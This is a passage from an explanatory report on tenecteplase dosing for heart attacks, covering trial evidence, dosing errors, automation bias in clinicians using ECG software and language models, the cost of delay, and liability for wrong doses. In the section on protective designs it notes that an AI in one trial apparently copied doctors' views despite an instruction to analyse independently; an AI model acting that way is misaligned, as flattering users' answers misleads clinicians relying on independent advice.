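The same research group then tested half doses from the start. *STREAM-2* (Van de Werf, Ristić and colleagues, 2023) randomised 604 patients aged 60 or over who had come within three hours of their first symptoms and could not have PCI within an hour. Of these, 401 were assigned to half-dose tenecteplase, with a catheter examination 6 to 24 hours later, and 203 to immediate PCI. Patients typically received the drug 10 minutes after randomisation, while PCI began after 81 minutes.

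| Result | Half-dose tenecteplase | Immediate PCI |
|---|---|---|
| ST elevation at least halved after the last catheter examination | 85.2% | 78.4% |
| Death, shock, heart failure or another heart attack within 30 days | 12.8% | 13.3% |
| Death within 30 days | 9.3% | 8.9% |
| Intracranial haemorrhage | 1.5% (6 patients) | 0% |

The drug clearly opened arteries. At the first catheter examination, 54% of patients who had received it had normal flow, compared with 19% of those still waiting for PCI. The estimate for clinical outcomes is less precise, with a relative risk of 0.96 and a confidence interval from 0.62 to 1.48, a range from 38% fewer bad outcomes to 48% more.

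Disappointingly, six patients had haemorrhages, and three of them died. Three of the six cases involved serious breaches of the protocol. Two patients received a full treatment dose of heparin during rescue PCI although they had already had enoxaparin, and the third had uncontrolled high blood pressure.

Leaving out those three cases would lower the rate to 0.75%, but that would understate the risk, since hospitals outside trials make the same mistakes. Keeping to the protocol also did not protect everyone. One of the other three was a 66-year-old man who weighed 82 kg, had normal blood pressure and received 22.5 mg. He bled on the second day and was left severely disabled.

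All six patients were between 60 and 74, a range that includes the man of 72. Of the 289 patients under 75 assigned to half-dose tenecteplase, 2.1% had a brain haemorrhage, compared with none of the 112 older patients. The drug is unlikely to be safer in older people, so chance probably explains part of the difference. Another possible reason is the 30 mg intravenous dose of enoxaparin that the protocol added for patients up to 75. Four of the six had received it, but most patients of that age probably had too, so this is weak evidence that it contributed.

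*Pharmaco-Invasive Strategy With Half-Dose Tenecteplase in Patients With STEMI* (2024) pools the STREAM and STREAM-2 trials, and the combined results are fairly reassuring for patients aged 75 or over. None of the 209 patients (97 from STREAM and 112 from STREAM-2) had a brain haemorrhage, so the upper limit for the true rate is about 1.4% by the rule of three.

STREAM-2 had no full-dose group, so it can't show whether the 72-year-old man is safer with 22.5 mg than with 45 mg. The nearest comparison is a 2025 analysis, *Pharmaco-invasive strategy and dosing of tenecteplase*, of patients aged 60 to 74 who received full doses in STREAM or half doses in STREAM-2. ECGs improved and arteries opened about as often with either dose.

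Major bleeding outside the skull fell from 7.1% in the earlier trial to 0.3% in the later one. But it also fell from 6.0% to 0.7% among the PCI patients, who received no tenecteplase, so most of the improvement must have come from something else, such as inserting the catheter at the wrist.

The Australian threshold of 70 and a threshold of 75 are both reasonable readings of this evidence. The argument for 70 is that half a dose seems to open the artery about as often as a full dose and should cause less bleeding. No trial has shown that it causes less bleeding in a patient of 72.

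The recommendation also depends on whether the patient can get to a PCI hospital afterwards. In STREAM-2, 42% of the drug group had an urgent catheter examination for possible rescue PCI, compared with 36% in STREAM, where most patients had a full dose. Brieger and colleagues therefore recommend the half dose as part of a strategy in which the patient goes on to a PCI hospital. If a man of 72 is on an island with no way off that night, a doctor might prefer the better-tested full dose, but a program that uses only his age and weight can't take this into account.

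### How doses go wrong

Staff make dosing mistakes even with a five-row table. In ASSENT-2, the large trial that compared tenecteplase with alteplase, 96.4% of patients given tenecteplase received the correct dose, as did 95.1% of those given alteplase, according to Duke Health's *Caution Needed When Assessing Impact of Dosing Errors in Clinical Trials*. About 1 in 28 tenecteplase patients therefore got the wrong dose, even though the drug is simpler to dose and trial staff had a protocol to follow.

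Van de Werf and colleagues list the weight and dose of each STREAM-2 patient who had a stroke. Nine of these patients had received tenecteplase. Six of them received exactly half the standard dose for their weight, and the other three received the half dose for an adjacent weight band. A man of 59 kg received 17.5 mg instead of 15 mg, and two men of 80 and 82 kg received 20 mg instead of 22.5 mg. The crew may have used an estimated weight that someone later replaced with a measured one. A difference of 2.5 mg is unlikely to have caused any of the strokes.

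Reports from ordinary hospitals describe larger errors. In *Alteplase- and Tenecteplase-Related Errors and Risk Mitigation Strategies*, Ro, Taylor and Jones (2024) found 92 reports in Pennsylvania's safety reporting system from 2021 and 2022 of errors with the two drugs in stroke patients. The most common error was a wrong dose, at 48%. With alteplase, staff often made mistakes in the long process of calculating the dose and preparing and infusing the drug. With tenecteplase, the causes included staff being unfamiliar with the drug, confusing its uses, and misusing or bypassing the electronic record.

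These reports involved stroke patients, and they can't be used to calculate an error rate. But staff can also make the reverse mistake and use the stroke protocol for a heart attack. Tenecteplase was not approved for stroke in the United States until 2025, after these reports were filed. Emergency departments there now have more reason to stock it for both conditions, so staff will know the drug better but will also have more chances to use the wrong protocol.

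The drugs' abbreviated names add to the risk. Clinicians shorten tenecteplase to "TNK" and alteplase to "tPA", for tissue plasminogen activator. "tPA" is ambiguous even when heard correctly, because Genentech's label also describes tenecteplase as a tissue plasminogen activator (tPA). If a doctor asks for "100 of tPA", meaning the full alteplase regimen, and a nurse opens tenecteplase, the patient could receive twice the maximum tenecteplase dose in one injection. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American organisation that collects reports of drug errors, advises against both abbreviations.

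Vials cause another group of errors. In the United States, tenecteplase comes as 25 mg with 5.2 mL of water and as 50 mg with 10 mL, and both make a solution of 5 mg per millilitre. If a stroke kit and a cardiac kit are kept side by side and someone dissolves the 50 mg powder in 5.2 mL of water, the solution is almost twice as strong as it should be. The 4.5 mL for a half dose would then contain about 43 mg.

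In Britain, the MHRA restricts the 40 mg and 50 mg vials to heart attacks and tells staff to choose the vial by body weight. The 82 kg man needs 45 mg for a full dose, so the 40 mg vial is too small. For a half dose, either vial holds more than he should have. A nurse used to drawing up and injecting nearly all of a 50 mg vial has to stop at 4.5 mL and leave more than half behind.

Errors in weight matter less than any of these. If a crew guesses this man's weight 10% too low or too high, at 74 or 90 kg, the full dose changes by 5 mg, to 40 or 50 mg. Choosing the wrong age rule changes it by 22.5 mg. When time is short, staff gain more by confirming the protocol than by refining a plausible weight estimate.

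### Wrong doses and deaths

For years, the data appeared to show that patients die more often after a wrong dose. *Exploring the issues of appropriate dosing* looks back at GUSTO-I, in which the dose or the length of the infusion departed from the protocol for 13.5% of patients on streptokinase and 11.5% of those on alteplase. These patients had higher death rates at 24 hours and 30 days.

In *Relationship of incorrect dosing of fibrinolytic therapy and clinical outcomes* (2005), Mehta and colleagues tested whether the incorrect doses themselves caused harm. Staff in ASSENT-2 did not know which drug each patient received. Every patient was given a bolus labelled as tenecteplase and a bolus and infusion labelled as alteplase, but one of the two treatments was a placebo. Staff therefore sometimes gave the wrong dose of a placebo, which could not itself have caused harm.

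| Deaths within 30 days | Correct dose | Too much | Too little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real alteplase | 5.4% | 9.8% | 19.5% |
| Placebo alteplase | 5.4% | 10.0% | 23.5% |

Wrong doses of the placebo predicted death as strongly as wrong doses of the drug. Brain haemorrhage and major bleeding followed a similar pattern. The link is due to confounding, meaning that something else caused both the dosing errors and the deaths. Patients who received wrong doses were more often older, lighter and female, with lower blood pressure and worse heart failure. Adjusting for such differences removed most of the extra risk. Some patients may also have died or deteriorated partway through the infusion, and their dose would then have counted as too small.

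A wrong dose of tenecteplase could still cause harm. The comparison concerned alteplase, whose infusion staff can stop, and only about 5% of patients had a wrong dose, too few to rule out a moderate effect. An error that doubles a bolus may also be larger than most errors in a supervised trial.

The finding is still a warning for anyone who audits dosing software. If a hospital compares patients who received the recommended dose with patients who did not, the second group will probably do worse, even if the software has no benefit. Frail patients are the most likely to get a wrong dose and the least able to tolerate one, so a check that staff skip for the sickest patients misses those who need it most.

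### The check before the injection

The final check starts before anyone opens a vial, because the first three answers decide how much to prepare. For the man of 72, in a hospital that follows the Australian guideline, it might go as follows:

1. Weigh him, or take the best figure available and write down where it came from. A bed scale is better than his own answer, which is usually better than a guess by someone who has just met him.
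2. Confirm his date of birth and work out his age. Then read the exact wording of the local age rule.
3. Say what the drug is for. The words "heart attack" should appear on the protocol, the order and the screen.
4. Read the full name and strength on the vial, and use the water from the same pack. Check that the vial holds enough for the dose.
5. Draw up the dose in millilitres, here 4.5 mL, and compare the syringe with the milligrams on the order. Leave the rest in the vial so that nobody can inject it.
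6. Trace the drip line back to the bag. If it contains dextrose (glucose), flush it with saline before and after the injection.
7. Check which anticoagulants he has already had today, and work out the next dose separately.
8. Have a second person find the dose from the weight, the age and the protocol.
9. Pause and say the patient's name, the drug, the indication, the dose and the volume aloud. Anyone in the room can stop the injection.

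The sixth step deals with the risk that tenecteplase will form solid particles in a line that contains dextrose. No calculator can detect this, and part of a correct dose may never reach the patient in working form. A patient with diabetes whom the crew has just treated for low blood sugar may well have such a line. The MHRA allows injection through an existing line only if it carries 0.9% saline, and asks for the line to be flushed afterwards because some of a 4.5 mL dose can stay in the tubing.

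The anticoagulant, enoxaparin, needs a separate check because it has its own dosing rules. This man's dose would be about 61 mg at 0.75 mg per kilogram and 82 mg at 1 mg per kilogram. Both dosing levels occur in practice. Among the stroke patients in STREAM-2, two men of exactly his weight, aged 66 and 63, received first injections of 60 mg and 82 mg respectively. A program that reduces the tenecteplase dose for age is incomplete if it leaves the enoxaparin dose unchanged.

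This check also has to continue after the patient leaves. The two patients in STREAM-2 who received too much anticoagulant got their extra heparin, 5,000 and 7,000 units, at the hospital that performed the rescue PCI. Van de Werf and colleagues point out that teams need to communicate clearly when patients move quickly between them. A written record of each anticoagulant, with its dose and time, should go with the patient, and the catheter team should ask for it before giving any more anticoagulant. The MHRA also asks staff to record the brand name and batch number of the tenecteplase, which they can copy from the empty vial once the patient is on the way.

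The nine steps take perhaps a minute or two when read from a card, and several can be done at the same time, with one person weighing the patient while another checks the line. Brieger and colleagues say the drug should be given within 30 minutes of first medical contact, which leaves time for the whole check, but a crew working to a 10-minute target has to start it while the ECG is still printing.

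### What a second person and a scanner can catch

Many hospitals ask two people to check high-risk drugs, and some also scan the vial's barcode. Ro and colleagues list strategies that might prevent thrombolytic errors, but they studied reports of past errors and did not test the strategies. The case for each check therefore depends on which known errors it could catch.

A second person can catch the wrong box by reading its label and the wrong volume by comparing the syringe with the order. A dose from the wrong protocol is harder to notice because 22.5, 45 and 50 mg are all ordinary doses of tenecteplase.

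That is a reason to give the second person the weight table and a blank space to write the dose in, instead of asking whether 22.5 mg looks right. A second check also takes time, and in a two-person ambulance crew the checker is already driving or watching the monitor. A pharmacist or doctor on the phone can check the arithmetic but can't see the syringe.

A barcode scanner compares the vial with the electronic order, so it can't catch an error if nobody has entered the order. Failure to use the electronic record was among the causes of the tenecteplase errors that Ro and colleagues studied. Staff in a hurry might also skip the scan, or scan a spare copy of the patient's wristband.

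A scanner would catch the tenecteplase box in the "tPA" mix-up if the order named the right drug. It would do little to prevent a dosing error for the man of 72, because the full dose, the half dose, both stroke doses and the flat default can all come from the same 50 mg vial, and the scanner would accept that vial for any of them. It also can't measure how much of the drug is in the syringe. Staff still have to compare that volume with the dose by eye, and in an ambulance without a scanner they also have to read the name on the vial.

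## Keeping the clinician's review independent under time pressure

Checking the diagnosis, contraindications and dose protects the patient only if someone checks them against the ECG tracing, the patient and the protocol. A clinician who has already accepted the software's recommendation can go through the same steps, sign the record and still miss an error. Short deadlines make this more likely, and heart muscle dies while staff carry out each check.

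### How a review can fail

The FDA divides the errors caused by over-reliance on software into errors of commission and errors of omission. In an error of commission, the clinician follows wrong advice, such as by injecting an incorrect 50 mg dose shown on the screen. In an error of omission, the clinician fails to act because the software gave no prompt. For example, if no warning about anticoagulants appears, the clinician might not ask whether another hospital has prescribed them.

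Errors of commission often begin with anchoring, the tendency to adjust an answer already seen instead of working out a new one. A doctor who reads "STEMI" at the top of a tracing starts looking for ST elevation and may then accept a borderline lead as elevated.

Habituation has the opposite effect, because people who have dismissed many false warnings begin to dismiss all warnings unread, including correct ones. Many clinicians already distrust automatic ECG readings. In the interview study *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, several said their teachers had told them to ignore the readings, and one recalled a tracing labelled "STEMI" on which they could see no sign of one. The distrust has some basis, since *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* found mistakes in about 39% of the automatic readings of 526 patients' ECGs.

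However, distrust does not guarantee a careful review. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* examined 988 patients in Swedish primary care whose ECG machine had reported one of these rhythm disorders. The machine was wrong about 89 of them. The doctors, who were not working to a 10-minute deadline, left 36 of the 89 errors uncorrected, and 12 patients went on to receive an anticoagulant they did not need.

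Less experienced doctors seem to accept more automated ECG readings unchanged. In *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations*, doctors changed the automated reading for about 30% of 159,630 ECGs. Those with less than 15 years' experience changed 24.7%, and those with 16 to 23 years changed 41.5%. These figures don't show how many of the accepted readings were wrong, but a remote crew relying on software is more likely to include a less experienced reader.

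### Experiments with wrong readings

*Automation bias in medicine*, published in 2018, analysed 9,000 ECG readings by doctors in specialist training. A third of the ECGs had no automatic diagnosis, a third had one, which was wrong half the time, and the rest had several. A wrong automatic diagnosis reduced accuracy by 43% among trainees in cardiology and by 59% among the others. It also made the doctors' confidence a less reliable sign that they were right, so a colleague's confidence is weak reassurance if they have already seen the automatic diagnosis.

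A smaller experiment tested treatment decisions as well as diagnosis. In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009), 105 trainee doctors read one ECG and chose what to do. Some copies included a false computer reading of acute ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle. The false reading did not significantly change how the trainees interpreted the ECG, but 30% of those who saw it recommended reopening an artery, compared with 10% of those who did not.

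The study used only one ECG, so the size of the effect may not apply elsewhere. It still shows a weakness in a common safeguard, in which a program asks the doctor to confirm the ECG diagnosis and then proposes a drug. That confirmation checks only the diagnosis, which the false reading did not affect, so the doctor also needs to decide separately whether to treat.

A run of correct recommendations can make clinicians more likely to accept a wrong one. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists,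 the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

Staff would grow suspicious of dosing software that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases, and it would not stay in use for long. When software is wrong only once in 500 cases, they see hundreds of correct recommendations before an error, which gives them reason to trust it.

### Faulty AI advice in recent trials

Training in the critical use of AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course in this. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the investigators planted errors in the advice on three cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% consulted the advice.

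Doctors given error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. If the flawed advice lowered scores only in the three cases with errors, it lowered them by about 28 points in those cases. The doctors had more than 12 minutes per case, which is longer than NHS Grampian allows from first contact to injection.

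*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up trial, tested a remedy with 72 doctors, who received advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that contained errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and a rating of the advice for each case, shown as a percentage and a traffic light. The rating was an average from three language models of different families. Doctors who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't show whether the general accuracy figure or the case-by-case rating was responsible.

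The experiment closest to an emergency drug decision is reported in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026). In it, 228 American critical care doctors chose fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The written cases were complex, and the AI often did badly on them. Five experts had rated every possible choice in advance. Doctors took a median of 106 seconds per decision.

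| What the doctors saw | Best treatment chosen | If they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three formats differed significantly from no advice, although showing a single recommendation did significantly better than showing the options to avoid. Doctors shown one recommendation chose exactly that plan in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% without advice, and they were about as likely to move towards it when it was poor as when it was good. Their habit of adjusting poor advice to a neighbouring plan, with a little more or less fluid or drug, helped them because the neighbouring plan was often better. Some said that the recommendation had made them think harder about the patient.

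That kind of correction works when the right answer is close to the wrong one. The 82 kg man from the dosing example needs 45 mg in a hospital that starts half doses at age 75, and a doctor who raises a mistaken stroke dose of 20.5 mg by one band will not reach that. The experiment also gives little support to the idea behind FDA's criterion 3, that a list of options leaves the clinician's judgement freer than a single answer does.

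### Trials in which advice helped

Wrong advice does harm, but most advice from a good system is right. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised crossover trial in which AI help multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by about 2.5 in the first period. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and in 12 readings a pathologist adopted a wrong answer and did worse as a result. That rate, about one in ten wrong predictions, is far lower than the mammogram experiment would suggest. However, unlike a pathologist, who can look at the slide again, a crew can't take back a bolus.

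*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of combining a doctor with a customised version of GPT-4, in a trial with 70 doctors and 254 completed cases. Some doctors saw the AI's analysis from the start, and others wrote their own answer first. Average scores were 85% for those who saw the AI first and 82% for those who answered first, compared with 75% for doctors using conventional sources. After the doctors who answered first saw the AI's analysis, their score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

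These results support designing the software so that users notice when it is wrong, rather than removing it because they sometimes over-rely on it.

### Designs that protect independence

The clinician could record a reading before seeing the software's, for example by tapping "STEMI", "not STEMI" or "unsure" on a tablet. In Everett and colleagues' trial, this order did not improve scores. It took 57 seconds longer per case, though that difference could be due to chance. Doctors who saw the AI's output first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. But the AI alone scored at least as well as the doctors it assisted, so the trial provides little evidence about which order is safer when the software is wrong.

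Recording the clinician's reading first also reveals every disagreement with the software, and a disagreement is a good reason to send the tracing to a cardiologist. The clinician's reading should not automatically prevail, because the clinician may be worse at reading ECGs than the program. The software also has to read the ECG without access to the clinician's answer. Everett and colleagues saw signs that their AI was copying the doctors' views, despite an instruction to analyse the case independently first.

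A second design shows the inputs, and marks any that are missing, before it shows the dose. For the 72-year-old man, the screen might display "82 kg, weighed 14:02; heart attack; anticoagulant: unknown" and withhold the dose until someone has dealt with the unknown anticoagulant status. Staff can check these facts against the patient.

Explaining how the software reached its answer seems to help much less. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment in which clinicians who saw biased AI predictions were 61.7% accurate. Adding explanations raised this to 63.9%, not a significant improvement. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing doctors a language model's reasoning did not reduce the effect of its biased answers either, although the estimates were very imprecise.

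Withholding a doubtful answer also carries a risk. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested an AI that withheld some of its predictions. This reduced the harm from wrong predictions overall, but clinicians missed more cases of the condition. They may have taken a missing prediction to mean that nothing was wrong. A dosing program that gives no dose therefore needs to display the reason.

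The hospital can also have the user enter the weight and the indication again, without showing the values already in the record. If the two weights fall in different bands, or one entry is "stroke" and the other "heart attack", the program stops. This could catch another patient's weight or the wrong protocol. It won't catch a wrong weight if the nurse copies it from another window, and it gives staff one more chance to type pounds instead of kilograms.

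A second person catches more wrong doses if they have not heard the first answer. Suppose two people each miss 10% of wrong doses. If their mistakes are unrelated, 1% of wrong doses get past both. If the second person hears the first answer and repeats half of the first person's mistakes, 5% get past both. The caller should therefore give a remote checker the weight, age and protocol and ask for the dose, rather than ask whether 45 mg sounds right.

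The last design lets the software propose a dose but not place the order. This prevents a wrong dose from going ahead without anyone checking it, but it does not make anyone think independently. In all the experiments above, the software could only advise, and people still followed wrong advice.

### What a minute of delay costs

A doctor could reasonably object that spending a minute on checking may cause more deaths through delay than it prevents by catching errors. Whether it does depends on how quickly the drug's benefit falls as treatment is delayed.

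In *Early thrombolytic treatment in acute myocardial infarction*, Boersma, Maas and colleagues (1996) pooled 22 trials that compared a thrombolytic with a placebo or no thrombolytic in a total of 50,246 patients.

| Time from first symptoms | Lives saved per 1,000 patients treated |
|---|---|
| Up to 1 hour | 65 |
| 1 to 2 hours | 37 |
| 2 to 3 hours | 26 |
| 3 to 6 hours | 29 |
| 6 to 12 hours | 18 |
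| 12 to 24 hours | 9 |

The researchers fitted a curve to the results of the individual trials, in which x is the delay in hours. Its slope gives the cost of further delay:

```
lives saved per 1,000        = 19.4 − 0.6x + 29.3/x
lives lost per 1,000 per hour = 0.6 + 29.3/x²
```

One hour after the pain begins, delaying treatment loses lives at a rate of about 30 per 1,000 patients per hour, or one life for every 2,000 patients treated a minute later. The rate falls to about 8 at two hours and about 1.4 at six.

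Other estimates differ widely. An earlier analysis by the Fibrinolytic Therapy Trialists' Collaborative Group used only trials with at least 1,000 patients and found a steady loss of 1.6 lives per 1,000 patients for each hour of delay. Boersma and colleagues calculate a loss of roughly 33 lives per 1,000 per hour between the groups treated at about 45 and 95 minutes.

Eight trials provide more direct evidence, because their investigators randomly assigned patients to treatment before or after reaching hospital. The average delays were 2.1 and 3.1 hours, and treatment an hour earlier saved 21 lives per 1,000 patients (95% confidence interval about 9 to 33). The fitted curve predicts a loss of only about 5 lives per 1,000 over the same hour. Boersma and colleagues suggest that the randomised comparison may be more reliable. Patients with very large heart attacks tend to call for help early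 and older patients tend to wait, so without randomisation, patients treated early and late differ in more than the delay.

One of the eight trials, GREAT, took place in the part of Scotland that NHS Grampian now serves. Rawles (1996), in *Magnitude of benefit from earlier thrombolytic treatment in acute myocardial infarction*, analysed its 311 patients. According to GPnotebook's *Thrombolytic therapy in primary care*, delaying treatment by an hour at two hours from onset led to 21 additional deaths per 1,000 patients within 30 days and 69 within 30 months. The 30-month figure suggests that counting only early deaths understates the harm of delay, but it comes from a small trial.

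Terkelsen, Lassen and colleagues also argue in *Are we underestimating the full potential of early thrombolytic treatment* that the Boersma curve may underestimate the value of early treatment. However, the pooled trials date from 1983 to 1993, and their results may not apply exactly to patients who now go on to a PCI hospital. Plausible estimates for the first few hours range from 1.6 to 33 lives per 1,000 patients per hour.

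### When a check pays for itself

A check saves more lives than it costs if:

```
p × H > m × d
```

Here p is the chance that the check stops a harmful error in a given patient, H is how much stopping the error reduces the risk of death, m is the number of minutes the check adds, and d is the risk of death added by each minute of delay. If each hour of delay leads to 21 more deaths per 1,000 patients, d is 0.35 per 1,000.

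The table shows how often a check that adds one minute must stop an error to break even. The harm figures are rough estimates. For a patient with no clot, H is based on an assumed 1% risk of brain haemorrhage, with half of haemorrhages fatal. The second row uses the earlier formula for contraindications, which allows for the benefit the patient loses by going without the drug. The third row is based on the assumption that a thrombolytic kills half of the patients with an aortic dissection who would otherwise have lived.

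| Error the check stops | Deaths averted per 1,000 errors stopped | At 33 lives per hour | At 21 lives per hour | At 1.6 lives per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug given to a patient with no clot | 5 | 1 in 9 patients | 1 in 14 | 1 in 190 |
| Drug given despite a 10% risk of brain haemorrhage | 15 | 1 in 27 | 1 in 43 | 1 in 560 |
| Drug given to a patient with a dissection | 500 | 1 in 900 | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 19,000 |

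In the selected chest-pain group described earlier, 15% of the AI's alarms were false. A one-minute review of the ECG that caught half of them would prevent an error in about 1 patient in 13. That benefit would only just outweigh the harm of the delay under the middle estimate of 21 lives per hour, but would easily outweigh it under the lowest estimate.

Whether to check for aortic dissection depends on how long the check takes. Sharkey and colleagues found one dissection among 2,523 activations of the catheter laboratory. If each hour of delay loses 21 lives, a one-minute check would lose more lives than it saved. A ten-second question about sudden, tearing pain causes a sixth of the delay and is worth asking if it catches about 3 in 10 dissections.

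The case for the dose check is weaker than its place in most protocols suggests. In ASSENT-2, about 1 in 28 patients given tenecteplase received the wrong dose. To justify the delay, a one-minute check that caught every such error would have to prevent about 10 deaths per 1,000 errors. A dose that is wrong by one weight band is unlikely to do that much harm, but a doubled bolus might. Rare, large errors are therefore the main reason to accept a delay for the check, and it is better to check without delaying treatment at all.

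Waiting 10 minutes for a second ECG, as Queensland Health's form requires, loses more lives to delay than any other check. At 21 lives per 1,000 patients for each hour of delay, the wait loses 3.5 lives per 1,000. If its only benefit were to spare patients with no clot, it would have to stop treatment in 70% of patients to make up for this. For someone who arrives six hours after the pain began, the curve gives a much smaller loss, and the wait would be worthwhile if it spared about 1 patient in 21. A clear STEMI 40 minutes after onset therefore justifies less waiting than a doubtful tracing after six hours.

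The rule counts only deaths, so it leaves out disability after a brain haemorrhage and heart failure after a longer blockage. Including the two would have opposite effects on its result. The rule can be used to rank checks by value, but d is uncertain by a factor of twenty, so it can't be used to decide a close case for one patient.

### Checks that run while someone prepares the drug

In the break-even rule, m is how long a check delays the injection, not how long the check takes. A two-minute check that finishes before the drug is ready causes no delay, so it is worth doing even if it rarely stops an error. The table gives rough estimates for a team with at least two people free.

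| Check | What a colleague can do meanwhile | Delay to the injection |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician's own reading of the ECG | Insert the drip, start the questions | A few seconds |
| Contraindication questions | Fetch and dissolve the drug | Little, unless an answer raises a doubt |
| Weight, age and dose rule | Dissolve the drug | None |
| Second person's calculation of the dose | Dissolve the drug | None if a third person or someone on the phone does it |
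| Comparing the syringe with the order, then reading the details aloud | Nothing | 15 to 20 seconds |
| Second ECG after 10 minutes | Everything else | Up to 10 minutes, or none if an ambulance crew recorded the first |

The clinician has to confirm the indication first, because it determines which kit to open. A colleague can then dissolve the powder before anyone has confirmed the patient's weight, because a 50 mg vial holds enough for any heart attack dose and the final dose affects only the volume drawn into the syringe.

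This overlap matters most under the shortest targets. The questions on Queensland's form and the nine-step check before the injection take more than half of NHS Grampian's 10-minute target if done one after the other, not counting the time needed to attach electrodes or phone the coronary care unit. They might add less than a minute if done alongside the preparation. Queensland Health and the Australian guideline allow 30 minutes, which is enough time for either arrangement.

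Delay increases deaths even within a longer target time, so a team that finishes its checks at 12 minutes has no reason to wait. If each hour of delay leads to 21 more deaths per 1,000 patients, injecting at 30 minutes instead of 10 leads to 7 more deaths per 1,000. At the lowest estimate, it leads to about one more death per 2,000.

A two-person ambulance crew is the least able to do tasks at the same time, particularly if one of them is driving. The crew can phone a hospital while the ECG is recording, so that someone there looks up the dose while the paramedic dissolves the drug. Preparing the drug early puts pressure on the crew to go ahead, because a full syringe makes the decision seem already made. The crew can keep most of the time saved by leaving the dissolved drug in its vial until someone has checked for contraindications and settled the dose. If the drug turns out to be unsuitable,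 the crew wastes one vial.

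## Who is accountable when a recommendation is followed

Suppose an emergency doctor in a small hospital treats a 55 kg woman for a heart attack. Nobody has entered her weight, so the dosing program defaults to the dose for the heaviest weight band and recommends 50 mg of tenecteplase. The doctor accepts the dose, a cardiologist on the phone agrees with the plan, and a nurse injects 10 mL. The correct dose was 30 mg, or 6 mL. That night the woman bleeds into her brain and survives with severe disabilities.

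The developer, the hospital, the doctor, the nurse and the cardiologist each had a chance to prevent the error. Whether each is accountable for it depends on the kind of accountability.

| Kind of accountability | What someone has to establish | Who answers | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional duty | A clinician fell below the standards of the profession | The individual doctor, nurse or paramedic | Retraining, restrictions or loss of the licence |
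| Negligence | Someone who owed the patient a duty of care was careless, and this caused the injury | Clinicians, the hospital or the developer, usually through an insurer | Compensation |
| Product liability | A product was defective, and the defect caused the injury | The manufacturer, and sometimes an importer or someone who modified the product | Compensation |
| Duty to learn and disclose | The organisation did not investigate, report the incident or tell the patient | The hospital, and the manufacturer if the program is a medical device | An explanation, changes in practice or a regulator's penalty |

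If a colleague had noticed the 50 mg dose before the injection, nobody would owe compensation, but the hospital would still have to find the fault before the next patient arrived.

### What each party has to explain

The developer has to explain why the program calculated a dose when the weight field was empty. A single check for a missing weight would have stopped the calculation. The developer should also have told hospitals what the program does with an empty field, although a warning in a manual is a poor substitute for that check because clinicians are unlikely to consult the manual while treating a heart attack.

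The hospital chose the program and may have configured it. If its staff set 50 mg as the default, much of the responsibility moves from the developer to the hospital. Either way, the hospital could have found the fault before launch by testing the program on one made-up patient with the weight left blank. Its managers also decide whether the department has a bed scale and enough staff for a second person to check the dose.

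The doctor could see the patient, and the dose table has only five rows. A reasonable doctor would probably want at least an estimated weight before ordering a drug dosed by weight. In the doctor's defence, the screen did not show that the weight was missing, and 50 mg is an ordinary dose for a heavier patient.

The nurse has a separate professional duty and cannot rely on the order alone. *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, Mello's teaching material for nurses, describes a bedside nurse who receives alerts from an AI tool that the hospital chose. The woman's nurse was in a similar position. With the weight table, the nurse could have questioned a 10 mL dose for someone who obviously weighed far less than 90 kg. If the hospital had trained staff to inject whatever the program displayed, it shares the blame for the nurse's failure to question the dose.

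What the cardiologist is accountable for depends on what was said on the phone. If the doctor sent only the ECG and asked whether it showed a STEMI, the cardiologist is accountable for the diagnosis. A cardiologist who heard "50 mg" and agreed without asking for the patient's weight has also approved the dose. American states differ on when an adviser who never meets the patient owes that patient a duty of care. A cardiologist on call for the hospital is more likely to owe one than a cardiologist who answers the phone as a favour to a friend.

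The developer and the hospital have the weakest excuses, because they could have found this fault months earlier, when no patient was waiting. The doctor is still responsible for finding out the patient's weight.

### Proving that the dose caused the bleed

About 1 in 100 patients bleed into the brain after a correct dose, so the woman might have bled after 30 mg too. In an ordinary negligence claim, she has to show that the extra 20 mg was more likely than not to have caused the haemorrhage. If the only evidence is statistical, the calculation is:

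```
probability that the error caused the injury
    = (risk with the error − risk without it) / risk with the error
```

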